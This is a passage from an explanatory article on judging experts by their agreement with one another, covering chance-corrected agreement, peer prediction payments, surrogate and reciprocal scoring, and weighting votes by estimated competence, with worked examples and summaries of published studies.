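of patients. Two colleagues agree on 82% of the patients with tumours (0.9² + 0.1²) and 74.5% of the healthy ones (0.85² + 0.15²), which comes to

0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.745 = 75.3%

Hugo ranks first, although his answers provide no information about any patient. Comparing each radiologist with the majority of the others still ranks him first, with a pseudo-competence of 0.848 compared with 0.823 for the others.

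The ranking is correct in the sense that Hugo has the higher competence as we have defined it. He is right about 90% of patients and his colleagues about 85.5%. But competence counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad, and few patients have tumours. Hugo's balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing by coin flip, while his colleagues' is 87.5%.

Kurvers and colleagues used balanced accuracy to judge their doctors for this reason, but they still ranked them by raw agreement. With the error rates in our example, someone who always says no ranks first only if fewer than about 13% of cases are positive. In their data, 17% of the women had breast cancer and 25% of the skin lesions were melanomas, so a doctor like Hugo would have ranked below colleagues like his. Such a doctor is more likely to rank first in ordinary practice if positive cases are rarer there than in these test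 sets.

### Correcting for rare answers

One solution is to subtract the agreement we would expect by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement depends on how often each person says yes. Hugo never does and a colleague does for 22.5% of patients, so by chance alone they would agree on 77.5%, exactly as often as they really do. Two colleagues would agree by chance on 0.775² + 0.225² = 65.1%.

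| | Hugo and a colleague | Two colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 77.5% | 75.3% |
| Expected agreement | 77.5% | 65.1% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.29 |
| Covariance | 0 | 0.20 |

Covariance, which the spectral method uses, solves the problem too. Hugo's answers never vary, so they cannot vary together with anyone else's.

The two corrections can still rank people differently. Suppose a cautious radiologist catches 60% of tumours and clears 99% of healthy patients, while a keen one catches 90% and clears 80%. Measured against one of Hugo's colleagues, the cautious one has the higher kappa (0.30 versus 0.25), but the keen one has the higher covariance (0.19 versus 0.16). Covariance rises with balanced accuracy, which is 79.5% for the cautious radiologist and 85% for the keen one. Kappa puts more weight on avoiding false alarms when positives are rare.

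Which of them the hospital should prefer depends on how much worse it is to miss a tumour than to recall a healthy patient. A single number can't settle that, so it is better to estimate a separate error rate for each answer, as the Dawid–Skene model does. Given enough patients, the model would show that Hugo catches no tumours and clears every healthy patient. But only about 20 of the 200 patients have tumours, so even with an answer key, an estimate that someone catches 90% of tumours would typically be off by about seven percentage points.

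Separate error rates can also help when most experts miss a rare answer. In the art study by Prelec and colleagues, art professionals judged whether works cost more than $30,000, and a third of the works did. The average professional had about a 30% chance of saying that a $100,000 work cost more than $30,000, but the majority said so only about 10% of the time. Each professional allows for expensive works being uncommon, so a majority vote counts that fact repeatedly.

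If ten radiologists each catch only 30% of a rare kind of tumour but raise a false alarm for just 5% of healthy patients, a yes is six times as likely for a patient with the tumour as for a healthy one. If 10% of patients have the tumour and three of the ten radiologists say yes, the probability of a tumour is about 74%, even though the majority says no. The surprisingly popular method made a similar correction for art, lowering the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

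This solution requires many questions on which "yes" means the same kind of thing. McCoy and Prelec showed this by reversing half the questions in each study, so that a vote for "true" became a vote for "false". The accuracy of the cultural consensus model, which estimates each person's tendency to say "true", then fell to about chance level in four of the seven studies, while the results of their own model hardly changed.

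### What a few known answers add

Looking up the answers to a few random questions can help test whether a pool's majority does better than chance, just as a single known answer to a unanimous question can help test the pool as a whole. Suppose the foundation looks up ten answers and finds that the majority was right on nine. If the majority were right only half the time, the chance of it getting at least nine right would be about 1%.

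Random checks work less well when one answer is rare. Ten random patients would include about one with a tumour, and Hugo would probably be right about the other nine. The hospital should also follow up patients for whom at least one radiologist said yes. These patients are not typical of all its patients, so it must then allow for how it chose them.

To find someone like Grace, we can look up the answers to questions on which a person disagrees with the majority of the others. In the earlier example, Grace is right on 55% of such questions, while each of her colleagues is right on only 23% of theirs. If we looked up ten answers for each person, we would expect Grace to be right on five or six and a typical colleague on two or three.

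Known answers can also turn a ranking into estimates of accuracy. Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva (2021), in *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts' Decision Quality*, do this for experts who never judge the same cases, such as doctors who each have their own patients. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a separate computer model on each expert's past decisions, so that it can predict what that expert would decide in a new case.
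2. Score each expert by how often her decisions match the models' combined prediction, giving more weight to cases where the models are confident.
3. Take all the cases with known answers and create artificial experts by making a chosen share of those answers wrong. Score them in the same way and fit a line that converts scores into accuracies.
4. Use the line to estimate each real expert's accuracy.

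We know exactly how accurate the artificial experts are, so we can use them to detect the mirror-image problem. If the models' predictions were usually wrong, more accurate artificial experts would get lower scores and the line would slope downwards.

The researchers also calculate each expert's share of correct decisions among her own cases with known answers. They estimate which of the two methods has the smaller error, and use that one or a mixture of both. The table gives the average error in percentage points, with the error from using only the expert's own known cases in brackets. The first three columns are for 20 simulated workers with accuracies from 61% to 80%, and the last is for 40 real people who judged whether product reviews were positive.

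| Known answers per person | Spam | Film reviews | Tax audits | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 (13.3) | 2.3 (13.2) | 4.1 (14.2) | 6.0 (9.6) |
| 30 | 1.5 (6.2) | 1.5 (6.5) | 3.7 (6.2) | 3.5 (3.8) |
| 100 | 1.4 (2.7) | 1.5 (3.5) | 3.4 (3.4) | 1.5 (1.5) |

With five known answers per person, the combined method is much better on all four tasks. However, estimating every simulated worker at the group's true average of 70.5% would produce an error of only 5 points. The method's 4.1-point error on tax audits is only slightly better than that, while its results for spam and film reviews are a clearer improvement. Tax audits were also the hardest cases for a computer to predict, and the method depends on those predictions.

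For the real people, the advantage had nearly disappeared by 25 to 30 known answers each. Dong and colleagues point out that each person had made only 200 decisions, which is few for training a model, and that many experts have longer records. Real people may also be harder to assess because their mistakes are less random than those of the artificial experts. If they tend to go wrong on the same difficult cases as the models, the method will overestimate their accuracy.

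## What happens when experts know they are scored on agreement?

Suppose one of the foundation's forecasters believes an event has a 90% chance of happening and expects the crowd to say 60%. If the foundation pays her by the quadratic proxy score, which penalizes her by the squared distance between her forecast and the crowd's, she expects a penalty of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 for an honest answer and none for an answer of 60%, so she earns the most by keeping what she knows to herself.

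Scoring some questions against outcomes solves only part of the problem. If the foundation scores half the questions against outcomes and half against the crowd, and she doesn't know which are which, she will report 75%, halfway between her belief and the crowd's forecast, because that minimizes her expected penalty.

### Measuring experts and paying them

Most of the evidence in the earlier sections comes from people who had no reason to try to agree with each other. The Good Judgment Project ranked its volunteers by how well their forecasts matched real outcomes, and Witkowski and colleagues calculated proxy scores from those forecasts afterwards. Kurvers and colleagues also used existing data. These results show that agreement correlates with accuracy among people trying to be right, which may not hold for people trying to agree.

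If all the experts copy the same source, their agreement no longer measures their competence. Suppose five forecasters, who are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, learn that the foundation will pay them for agreement. They all start giving the answer in a well-known newspaper, which is right 60% of the time. Their perfect agreement makes them look infallible, but the accuracy of their majority answer has fallen from 83.7% to 60%. If only some of them switch to the newspaper, those who switch can score higher than the better forecasters who don't, as the newsletter readers did.

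The foundation could keep the scoring rule secret, which may work for a single survey. But if it uses the scores to decide whom to pay or invite back, experts will eventually work out that it rewards agreement.

There are still good reasons to pay experts for their answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, point out that forming an opinion takes effort and that reviewers may have motives to lie. For example, in *Paying for the Truth*, an experiment in India, farmers knew that their reports on their neighbours would help decide who got cash prizes, so they had a motive to exaggerate to help a friend.

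### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues designed payments based on comparing reports with each other that still reward honesty. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones, so 65% of all experiences are good.

A buyer who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If the organiser pays for matching reports, an honest complaint matches only 46% of the time, so the first buyer does better by claiming she was satisfied. Paying for agreement alone therefore discourages the reports most informative to other buyers.

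Under peer prediction, the organiser turns each report into a forecast of what another buyer will report. A report of "good" becomes a forecast that the other buyer has a 71% chance of saying "good", and a report of "bad" becomes a forecast of 54%. The organiser then scores this forecast against the other buyer's actual report. With the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, she gets:

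| Her report | The other buyer says "good" | The other buyer says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Bad | −0.62 | −0.77 |

Higher scores are better. After a bad experience, she expects a score of −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies. After a good experience, she expects −0.60 if she is honest and −0.67 if she lies. The score is proper, so her expected score is highest when the organiser's forecast matches what she should believe about the other buyer, and an honest report produces that forecast.

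The organiser can add a constant to make every payment positive, or multiply the scores to make honesty worth the effort. Large enough payments can also outweigh a conflict of interest. The buyer doesn't have to calculate anything, but she must trust the organiser to have the right probabilities. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these from past ratings. If she has other private information about the product, the organiser's forecast may differ from her own, and she might again earn more by lying.

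Honesty is a Nash equilibrium here, which means that nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest. But it is also an equilibrium for every buyer to say "good" regardless of their experience. Each buyer then scores −0.34, and one who switched to "bad" would score −0.62. If everyone is honest, buyers average only −0.63. Everyone saying "bad" is an equilibrium too, but the score is lower still, at −0.77.

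### Do people settle on empty answers?

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) explain that no design of this kind can rule out all such equilibria, because these designs compare reports only with each other. They ran an online game with nearly 2,000 participants to test whether people would find these equilibria.

In each round, the players visited a house that gave out M&M's and gummy bears. The share of M&M's at the house was equally likely to be 20% or 70%. Each player secretly received one sweet and then claimed to have one kind or the other. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. The same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds, and each player's bonus was her average payment per round, between $0.10 and $1.50.

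The researchers tried four payment rules under which honesty was an equilibrium:

| Payment rule | Games that settled on an empty agreement | Games in which everyone settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone claiming M&M's pays the most | about 46%, on M&M's | 5% at most |
| Both kinds of sweet pay equally | 36%, on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Claiming the same sweet is no longer an equilibrium | under 5%, with one player claiming a different sweet from the others | none |
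| Claiming the same sweet pays much less than honesty | under 2% | none |

Under the first rule, players earned about $0.91 per round by answering honestly and $1.50 by all claiming M&M's. The second rule was meant to make coordination harder, but players noticed that gummy bears were slightly more common and settled on those. The last two rules prevented most empty agreements but did not produce honest games. Under the third rule, more than half the players answered almost at random, perhaps because the payments were too complicated.

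Other participants played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two thirds of them were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty was the easiest choice for them, and that the other payment rules encouraged people to look for better strategies.

This is strong evidence that people can find empty equilibria, but the game made them unusually easy to find. Players met the same partners every round, and the instructions said that false claims were acceptable. Participants on flat pay also had nobody to coordinate with, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of having partners. Because the sweet was in front of the players, honest reporting took no effort, so the experiment couldn't test whether payment encourages effort.

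Rewards may work better when people have a reason to hide the truth. Gao and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of psychologists about their own questionable research practices. One group's incentive for honesty was the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. This group admitted to more questionable practices than a control group.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models on tasks where strong supervision is unavailable. Empty agreements could be a problem here too, because training gives a model many chances to learn which answers earn a reward.

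### Paying only for agreement beyond chance

With several questions, the organiser can make the simplest empty agreements worthless. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) reviews methods of this kind. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* uses the name "output agreement" for the plain method, which scores people by how many questions they agree on. The improved version pays one point when two experts agree on the same question, but takes one away when one expert's answer to a question matches the other's answer to a different question. The expected payment is then

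agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

Suppose Ana answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, Ben answers 80% correctly, and they agree on 74% of questions. If yes and no are equally common, their answers to different questions match 50% of the time. Each expert's score is the first match rate minus the second, which averages 0.24. If both always say yes, they match every time in both comparisons and score zero.

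Hugo, the radiologist who always reports no tumour, earns nothing for the same reason. Two of his colleagues earn about 0.10 when compared with each other. The expected payment is the numerator of Cohen's kappa.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to questions with more than two answers. Its "correlated agreement" method counts two answers as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. In film reviews, for example, four and five stars might count as a match. The paper proves that no equilibrium scores higher than honesty, and that people who answer without looking at the question score strictly lower. Reversing every answer can still score as high as honesty, so the mirror-image problem remains.

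According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), two people and two questions are enough if the organiser knows which pairs of answers tend to occur together. Otherwise, the organiser can learn this from reports on many questions, with almost the same guarantee. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) builds on this method, using separate sets of bonus and penalty tasks to reward participants who train a machine-learning model together.

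But these payments reward agreement whether it comes from studying the question or from copying the same source. Two forecasters who are each right 90% of the time and work independently earn 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 per question. If they both copy a newsletter whose answer is yes half the time, they earn 0.50, however inaccurate it is. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, note that without known answers, no mechanism can guarantee honest forecasts if people have outside information that lets them coordinate.

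### Surrogate scoring rules

Liu and colleagues try to recover the score each forecast would get if the outcome were known. They compare the forecast with a reference answer that is sometimes wrong, then correct for the errors. They assume that forecasters' information is conditionally independent.

Let S(f, 1) be the Brier score of a forecast f if the true answer is yes, and S(f, 0) its score if the answer is no. Let e₁ be the chance that the reference is wrong when the truth is yes, and e₀ the chance that it is wrong when the truth is no. We need a score R(f, 1) to give when the reference says yes, and a score R(f, 0) to give when it says no, so that on average the forecaster gets the score she deserves:

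(1 − e₁) R(f, 1) + e₁ R(f, 0) = S(f, 1)

e₀ R(f, 1) + (1 − e₀) R(f, 0) = S(f, 0)

These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

R(f, 1) = [(1 − e₀) S(f, 1) − e₁ S(f, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

R(f, 0) = [(1 − e₁) S(f, 0) − e₀ S(f, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

Suppose the reference answer is no for 30% of true yeses and yes for 20% of true noes, and a forecaster believes the event has a 90% chance. The table compares the scores for an honest forecast of 0.9 and a forecast of 0.6. Lower scores are better.

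| | Forecast of 0.9 | Forecast of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the truth is yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Brier score if the truth is no | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Surrogate score if the reference says yes | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Surrogate score if the reference says no | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| Expected score, by either method | 0.09 | 0.18 |

If the truth is yes, her honest forecast of 90% has an expected surrogate score of 0.7 × (−0.47) + 0.3 × 1.13 = 0.01, which equals its Brier score. If the truth is no, the expected score is 0.2 × (−0.47) + 0.8 × 1.13 = 0.81, which also equals its Brier score. She expects the reference answer to be yes only 65% of the time, but reporting 90% still gives her the best expected score.

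The correction makes individual scores noisier. The honest forecast's two possible surrogate scores are 1.60 apart, twice the gap between its Brier scores, because we divided by 0.5. If both error rates were 45%, we would divide by 0.1, and the gap would be ten times the Brier gap. If the error rates add up to 1, the reference contains no information, and the method gives everyone a score of zero.

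To get a reference answer, Liu and colleagues pick another forecaster at random and turn her probability into a yes or no by chance, so that a forecast of 0.7 becomes a yes 70% of the time. They estimate the error rates by counting how often one, two and three such answers to the same question are all yes. If r is the share of questions whose true answer is yes, the expected frequencies are:

one yes: r(1 − e₁) + (1 − r)e₀

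two yeses: r(1 − e₁)² + (1 − r)e₀²

three yeses: r(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − r)e₀³

In our example, if 40% of the true answers are yes, these come to 40%, 22% and 14.2%. Working backwards from these frequencies gives two solutions, the correct one and one in which 60% of the true answers are yes and the reference is usually wrong. To choose between them, the organiser only needs to know whether yes or no is the more common true answer. A hospital knows that most of its patients don't have tumours, so this is easier to check than whether its radiologists are usually right.

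With enough forecasters and questions, honesty is each forecaster's best strategy even if others lie. This holds as long as everyone uses the same strategy on every question and the questions are similar enough for the error rates to stay the same. The guarantee is stronger than a Nash equilibrium because a forecaster doesn't have to trust the others to be honest.

Liu and colleagues tested the surrogate scores on 14 existing datasets. The correlation with real Brier scores was above 0.8 in nine of them. Among the 10% of forecasters with the best surrogate scores, 40% were also in the top 10% by real Brier score, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The surrogate scores were about 20% too low on average. Shared mistakes could explain this, because a forecaster who makes the same mistake as the reference gets too good a score.

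When the researchers kept only four or five forecasts per question, the correlations fell, and proxy scores more often reached the highest correlations. The foundation has five forecasters, so it might not gain much from the more complicated method. The forecasters in these tests also were not paid by surrogate scores, so the tests show how well the scores measure accuracy but not whether they make people honest.

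### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explicitly ask forecasters to predict other people's forecasts. They recruit forecasters with strong track records, divide them into two teams that don't communicate, and reward each person for being close to the other team's median forecast. If the other team is likely to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to research the question too.

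Low-effort equilibria are still possible. For example, if experts are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they could all answer zero and collect the full reward. Karger and colleagues show that in a simple model, one forecaster who always works hard is enough to prevent this, if the prize requires everyone to agree and the others know that such a forecaster is taking part. They also suggest keeping team membership anonymous, so that friends on opposite teams can't coordinate.

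Private information is harder to deal with. A forecaster who has read an untranslated article has an incentive to ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each member has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, a team of three has a 73% chance of missing it, while a team of 50 has a 0.5% chance.

Forecasters may also rely too much on what everyone knows. Suppose a widely published estimate of deaths from an epidemic is 200,000, and a forecaster's own model gives 400,000. She trusts both equally, so her honest estimate is 300,000. She expects the other forecasters' models to give 300,000 on average, and the forecasters to report halfway between that and the published figure, at 250,000. To agree with them, she should report 250,000 too. If they reason the same way, she should go down to 225,000,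 and further rounds of this reasoning lead everyone to the published figure. The formal argument by Karger and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that forecasters have no shared starting estimate and that they care at least a little about the truth.

Their first study tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers offered one group $100 prizes for the forecasts closest to the outcomes, and another group the same prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, the prizes were awarded at random. The table shows median errors on a scale where the control group's mean is zero and lower is better.

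| Group | Best-guess forecasts | Forecasts of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for closeness to outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For best guesses, reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against real outcomes. For estimates of the whole range of possible values, it gave about two thirds of the improvement over the control group that scoring against real outcomes gave. People in both prize groups spent slightly longer on the survey than people in the control group.

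This result is encouraging, but the participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel that the researchers rewarded for accuracy. The participants couldn't change those forecasts by agreeing on an uninformative answer, so the study doesn't show what happens when two teams only predict each other.

The second study did use two such teams, each with about a dozen skilled forecasters. In August 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 different policies. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies by lives saved in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. Some of their conclusions fit later research, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But they ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. This comparison is rough because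 the definitions differed.

Their forecasts of total deaths are easier to check. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, but the actual figures were nearly 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Forecasters rewarded for matching the actual outcomes might also have underestimated the deaths, but no one could have detected the error from the close agreement between the teams.

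In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their true beliefs by only 15% on average. This suggests that skilled forecasters mostly stay honest under the rule, at least over two weeks and when they care about their reputation for accuracy.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes reciprocal scoring for long-range questions like the foundation's. The foundation has only five forecasters, so it would do better to copy the first study than the second. It could ask the five to predict an outside panel's forecasts, and pay the panel's members a flat fee or reward them for accuracy on questions that resolve soon.

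## How should the estimates be used to combine opinions?

A decision maker who has estimated the experts' competences can follow the top expert, keep a small group of good ones, or weight every vote. The last option is to ignore the estimates and take a plain majority or, for probabilities, a plain mean. For Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, whose competences are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and whose mistakes are independent, we can calculate how often each approach gives the right answer:

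| Rule | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| Follow Ana | 90.0% |
| Majority of Ana, Ben and Chloe | 90.2% |
| Everyone votes, log-odds weights from true competences | 91.2% |
| Everyone votes, log-odds weights from pseudo-competences | 90.2% |
| Plain majority of all four | 85.0% |

Every method that uses the correct ranking gains at least five points over the plain majority, and the choice among these methods matters much less. The plain majority does badly here partly because the four experts split two against two on 21% of questions, and a coin flip then decides the answer.

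Following the top expert works in this pool because Ana is much better than her colleagues, but it is a poor choice when the experts are nearly equal. In the 100-expert simulations of Sevüktekin and Singer, competences ran from 0.5 to 0.75, so even the best expert was right about 75% of the time. The top eleven experts in such a pool are right 73.5% of the time on average, but their majority would be right about 95.5% of the time. A second version of the program therefore combined the votes of the experts it consulted, using weights based on agreement. When it consulted more than ten experts per question, its accuracy was within one percentage point of what the best group of that size could achieve if their competences were known.

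### Why log-odds weights are optimal

A voting rule has to choose an answer for every possible pattern of votes. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, it can't do better than to choose the answer under which that pattern is more probable. Suppose Ana and Dev say yes while Ben and Chloe say no. The probability of these four votes is

if the answer is yes: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.0324

if the answer is no: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.0224

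so yes is the better answer, with a probability of about 59%. The log-odds weights give the same result. Ana and Dev have 2.20 + 0.41 = 2.60 between them, and Ben and Chloe have 1.39 + 0.85 = 2.23. The difference, 0.37, is the logarithm of 0.0324/0.0224. Comparing the two totals is always the same as comparing the two probabilities, so no other rule, however complicated, can be right more often.

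Sevüktekin and Singer also prove a simple upper limit on how often this rule is wrong. Each expert contributes a factor of

√(4p(1 − p))

and the error rate is at most the product of these factors. A coin-flipper's factor is 1, which changes nothing. An expert who is right 90% of the time has a factor of 0.6, and one who is right 60% of the time has a factor of 0.98. It takes 25 of the weaker experts to lower the limit as much as one of the stronger. Leaving out weak experts therefore costs little if the pool has a few strong ones.

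### Weights based on pseudo-competence

When the true competences are unknown, Sevüktekin and Singer propose using pseudo-competences in the same formula:

weight = log(pseudo-competence / (1 − pseudo-competence))

This changes the decision in our example:

| Expert | Vote | True competence | True weight | Pseudo-competence | Weight used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.730 | 0.99 |
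| Dev | Yes | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.580 | 0.32 |
| Ben | No | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.700 | 0.85 |
| Chloe | No | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.650 | 0.62 |

Yes wins by 2.60 to 2.23 with the true weights but loses by 1.32 to 1.47 with the weights based on agreement. Shrinking all the weights by the same proportion would not change any decision, but Ana keeps only 45% of her weight while Dev keeps 80%, because pseudo-competence understates the competence of the best experts the most.

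Weighting the experts by agreement lowers overall accuracy by only one percentage point, because the four split this way on only 5.5% of questions, and even then the correct weights give the right answer only 59% of the time. With enough questions, a method that estimates true competences from the agreement rates, such as cultural consensus theory, would lead to the right decision.

### When does the loss disappear?

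Pseudo-competence approaches true competence in a large pool of experts whose majority is nearly always right. Sevüktekin and Singer prove that as such a pool grows, the loss from weighting votes by pseudo-competence instead of true competence vanishes. They measure this loss in committee potential, which is half the average margin by which the right answer wins the weighted vote.

The proof requires that mistakes be conditionally independent, that the chance of a correct majority approach 1 as the pool grows, and that all competences stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1. The last condition is needed because the weight of a nearly infallible expert is hard to estimate. Someone who is right 99.9% of the time should get a weight of 6.9, but if the others' majority is right 95% of the time, she gets only 2.9. The error is much smaller for an expert with a competence of 0.7, who gets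 0.75 instead of 0.85 in the same pool.

The theorem also gives a rough guide for finite pools. If all competences are between 0.1 and 0.9, the weights keep at least 90% of the potential when the majority of each expert's colleagues is right about 98% of the time. Our four experts fall far short of this, and their weights keep only 54%. But the potential exaggerates the harm, because shrinking all the weights equally would lower it without changing any decision.

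Sevüktekin and Singer tested the rule on simulated pools of 10 to 75 experts with evenly spaced competences. When competences ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, the rule did almost as well as the true weights. When they ranged from 0.15 to 0.9, the plain majority was wrong on 37–40% of questions and the rule did clearly worse than the true weights, although the gap shrank as the pool grew.

A simple calculation shows that in a mixed pool of ten experts, the best expert's colleagues have a mean competence of 0.48, and their majority is wrong more often than right. Her pseudo-competence is therefore below one half, so the rule counts her vote against the answer she chose. With 16 experts, her colleagues' majority is right exactly half the time, and her vote counts in the right direction only in larger pools.

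These data are synthetic and satisfy the independence assumption exactly. The program also estimated the pseudo-competences from a million questions, so chance errors in the estimates had almost no effect.

### Linear weights for short records

With few questions, log-odds weights can make a group much less accurate than a plain majority vote would. Suppose five forecasters are each right 70% of the time. A plain majority vote is then the best rule, and it is right 83.7% of the time. Over ten questions, one forecaster happens to match the majority of the others every time, while each of the other four does so seven times. Her log-odds weight is infinite, so she decides every question alone and the group's accuracy falls to 70%.

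Sevüktekin and Singer suggest a linear weight for such cases:

weight = pseudo-competence − ½

The lucky forecaster now gets a weight of 0.5 and the others get 0.2 each, so the other four can outvote her if they all agree. The group is right 76.6% of the time, which is better than 70% but still worse than ignoring the estimates.

Linear weights work almost as well as log-odds weights when competences are moderate, because the log-odds weight is close to four times the linear one for anyone not far from one half. But they give outstanding experts too little weight. Someone who is right 99% of the time deserves about 11 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time, but linear weights give her about five times as much. Sevüktekin and Singer prove that, even if each expert answers only a few questions, the linear rule's error rate approaches zero as the pool grows, provided that the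 majority does better than chance and the added experts do not get too close to guessing.

They also describe a rule that starts with the plain majority and switches to weighted votes once a chosen error rate can be guaranteed. The guaranteed rate can't be lower than the number of experts divided by the square root of the number of questions, plus a term for the shrinkage. For the foundation's five forecasters and forty questions, the rate would be at least 0.79 even before adding the shrinkage term, so the guarantee is useless there.

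### How many people to keep

If mistakes are independent, more experts are nearly always better. In the simulated pool of 100, a simple majority vote of all the experts would be right about 99.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the top eleven. Small groups become more attractive when people share mistakes. The earlier formula for near-duplicate voters also applies to averages of numerical estimates. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, five people are as informative as about 1.67 independent ones, and fifty are only as informative as about 1.96. The average of the best five is therefore more accurate than the average of all fifty if the five have an error variance more than 15% below average. With independent errors, their variance would have to be more than 90% below average.

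Mannes, Soll and Larrick, in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, compared these options on 40 sets of laboratory estimates, such as temperatures and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts of the US economy by professional economists. They ranked people by their past accuracy, not by agreement. The table shows how much smaller each method's error was than the average individual's:

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
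|---|---|---|
| Mean of everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Person who did best last time | 12% | 15% |
| Person with the best full record | 25% | 10% |
| Mean of the 2–10 who did best last time | 34% | 26% |
| Mean of the 2–10 with the best full records | 42% | 24% |

Following the top person was the worst choice in both kinds of data, even when that person was chosen on a real track record. The economist who topped a *Wall Street Journal* panel of about fifty in late 2005 ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation in the following six months. Selected groups did much better than the top person but only modestly better than the plain mean. Among the economists, a group of three chosen on the latest results was enough to beat the mean of the whole panel. For the laboratory estimates, beating the mean took a group of seven chosen on a full record.

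Following one forecaster worked better for Himmelstein and colleagues, but they chose the one whose forecasts were closest to the crowd's. A forecaster chosen for having the best past results may rank first because of a few lucky extreme forecasts.

### Selecting forecasters by peer scores

Wang and colleagues tested whether agreement can replace past accuracy in choosing the group, using 14 datasets of 20 to 3,086 people each. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (a contest run by a US intelligence research agency), and seven from the studies by Prelec and colleagues on state capitals, art prices and similar topics.

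They ranked forecasters by one of five peer assessment scores, which included proxy scores, surrogate scores and correlated agreement. For each question they kept the top ten forecasters who had answered it, or a number equal to 10% of the whole pool if that was larger. They then took either the plain mean or an extremized mean of those forecasts.

For comparison, they also applied both kinds of mean to everyone's forecasts, and used a statistical model that infers the answers directly from all the forecasts. The table below shows average Brier scores, halved to match the scale used earlier. The surrogate score is the example of a peer score. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25.

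| Method | Good Judgment Project | Hybrid competition | Prelec and colleagues' data | All 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of everyone | 0.081 | 0.090 | 0.205 | 0.145 |
| Extremized mean of everyone | 0.041 | 0.072 | 0.263 | 0.159 |
| Statistical model | 0.057 | 0.132 | 0.226 | 0.157 |
| Mean of the selected group | 0.044 | 0.079 | 0.166 | 0.112 |
| Extremized mean of the selected group | 0.034 | 0.073 | 0.206 | 0.128 |

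The mean of the selected group had the best overall score, and its error was 22% lower than that of the mean of everyone. The other four peer scores reduced error by 21–24%, and the differences between the five were not statistically significant. Each of them was significantly more accurate than the mean of everyone on eight to ten datasets and significantly less accurate on one.

Some of this gain requires no ranking. On both sets of tournament data, the extremized mean of everyone did slightly better than the plain mean of the selected group. Selection still improved the extremized mean from 0.041 to 0.034 on the Good Judgment Project, but it made no real difference in the hybrid competition. A tournament organiser should therefore try extremizing first.

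Selection was most useful on the data from Prelec and colleagues, where the majority was right on only 58–76% of questions and extremizing made the errors worse. Selection also beat, by 0.166 to 0.211, a method that doubles people's average forecast and subtracts their average prediction of others' forecasts. If people say 60% on average but expect others to say 70%, that method gives 50%.

The statistical model was the least dependable. It was almost perfect on two of these seven datasets and worse than always forecasting 50% on four. Wang and colleagues think peer scores are safer because they only determine whose forecasts are averaged, and the mean is usually moderate even if the ranking is poor.

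Selection by peer scores also failed on some datasets. On one from the hybrid competition, all ten versions of the method did slightly worse than the mean of everyone. On another, with 20 people and 90 questions, all ten scored worse than always answering 50%, while the mean of everyone scored slightly better than that.

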